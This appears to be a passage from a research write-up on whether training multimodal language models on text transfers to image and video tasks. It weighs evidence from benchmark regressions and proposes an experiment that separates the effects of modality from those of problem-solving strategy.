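This is strong evidence that a better language model makes a better system for answering questions about images, but weaker evidence that training on text improves a model's visual perception. The benchmarks include scientific puzzles, charts and documents, where much of the difficulty may lie in reasoning about what the encoder has already extracted. Training on written scripts improved reasoning about videos but slightly lowered perception scores, which also suggests that text helps more with reasoning than with perception.

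Some text benchmarks had negative weights in the formula, so higher scores on them predicted lower accuracy on images when scores on the other benchmarks were held constant. Li and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the format of those tests. Because there were over 200 benchmarks and only 34 language models, the weight of any single benchmark is uncertain. The weights also don't show what would happen to accuracy on images if a developer improved only the ability that one benchmark tests.

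### Modality as a cause and as a proxy

Modality seems to predict transfer mainly because tasks with the same kind of input tend to need the same features, often have the same form of answer and are more likely to have overlapping data. Where these similarities don't match modality, transfer mostly follows the similarities. It fails between two text tasks that need different strategies, but succeeds from written scripts to videos when the questions need the same strategy. The second component in Epoch AI's benchmark scores, though weak, also groups OSWorld, which requires a model to interpret screens, with other agent tasks rather than with vision tests.

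But input format also has some effect of its own. Features for edges and colours have no direct use in text. Mapping one modality to another can lose detail, and a model that easily handles a grid of numbers as a picture can fail when given the same grid as text. These problems are reasons to expect less transfer across modalities even when two tasks require the same reasoning. They are probably smallest when the model already has a good encoder for the new input and the relevant facts are easy to put into words.

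A direct test would separate the effects of modality and strategy, as Goudarzi and colleagues separated method from topic. Researchers could train copies of one multimodal model on four sets of problems, one matching the target task in both modality and strategy, one in modality only, one in strategy only, and one in neither. The sets would need the same amount of data and the same answer format, with any overlapping examples removed. If modality is only a proxy for strategy, copies trained on problems that share the target's strategy should improve equally whether those problems use text or images. Any remaining advantage from training in the target's modality would measure the input format's own contribution.
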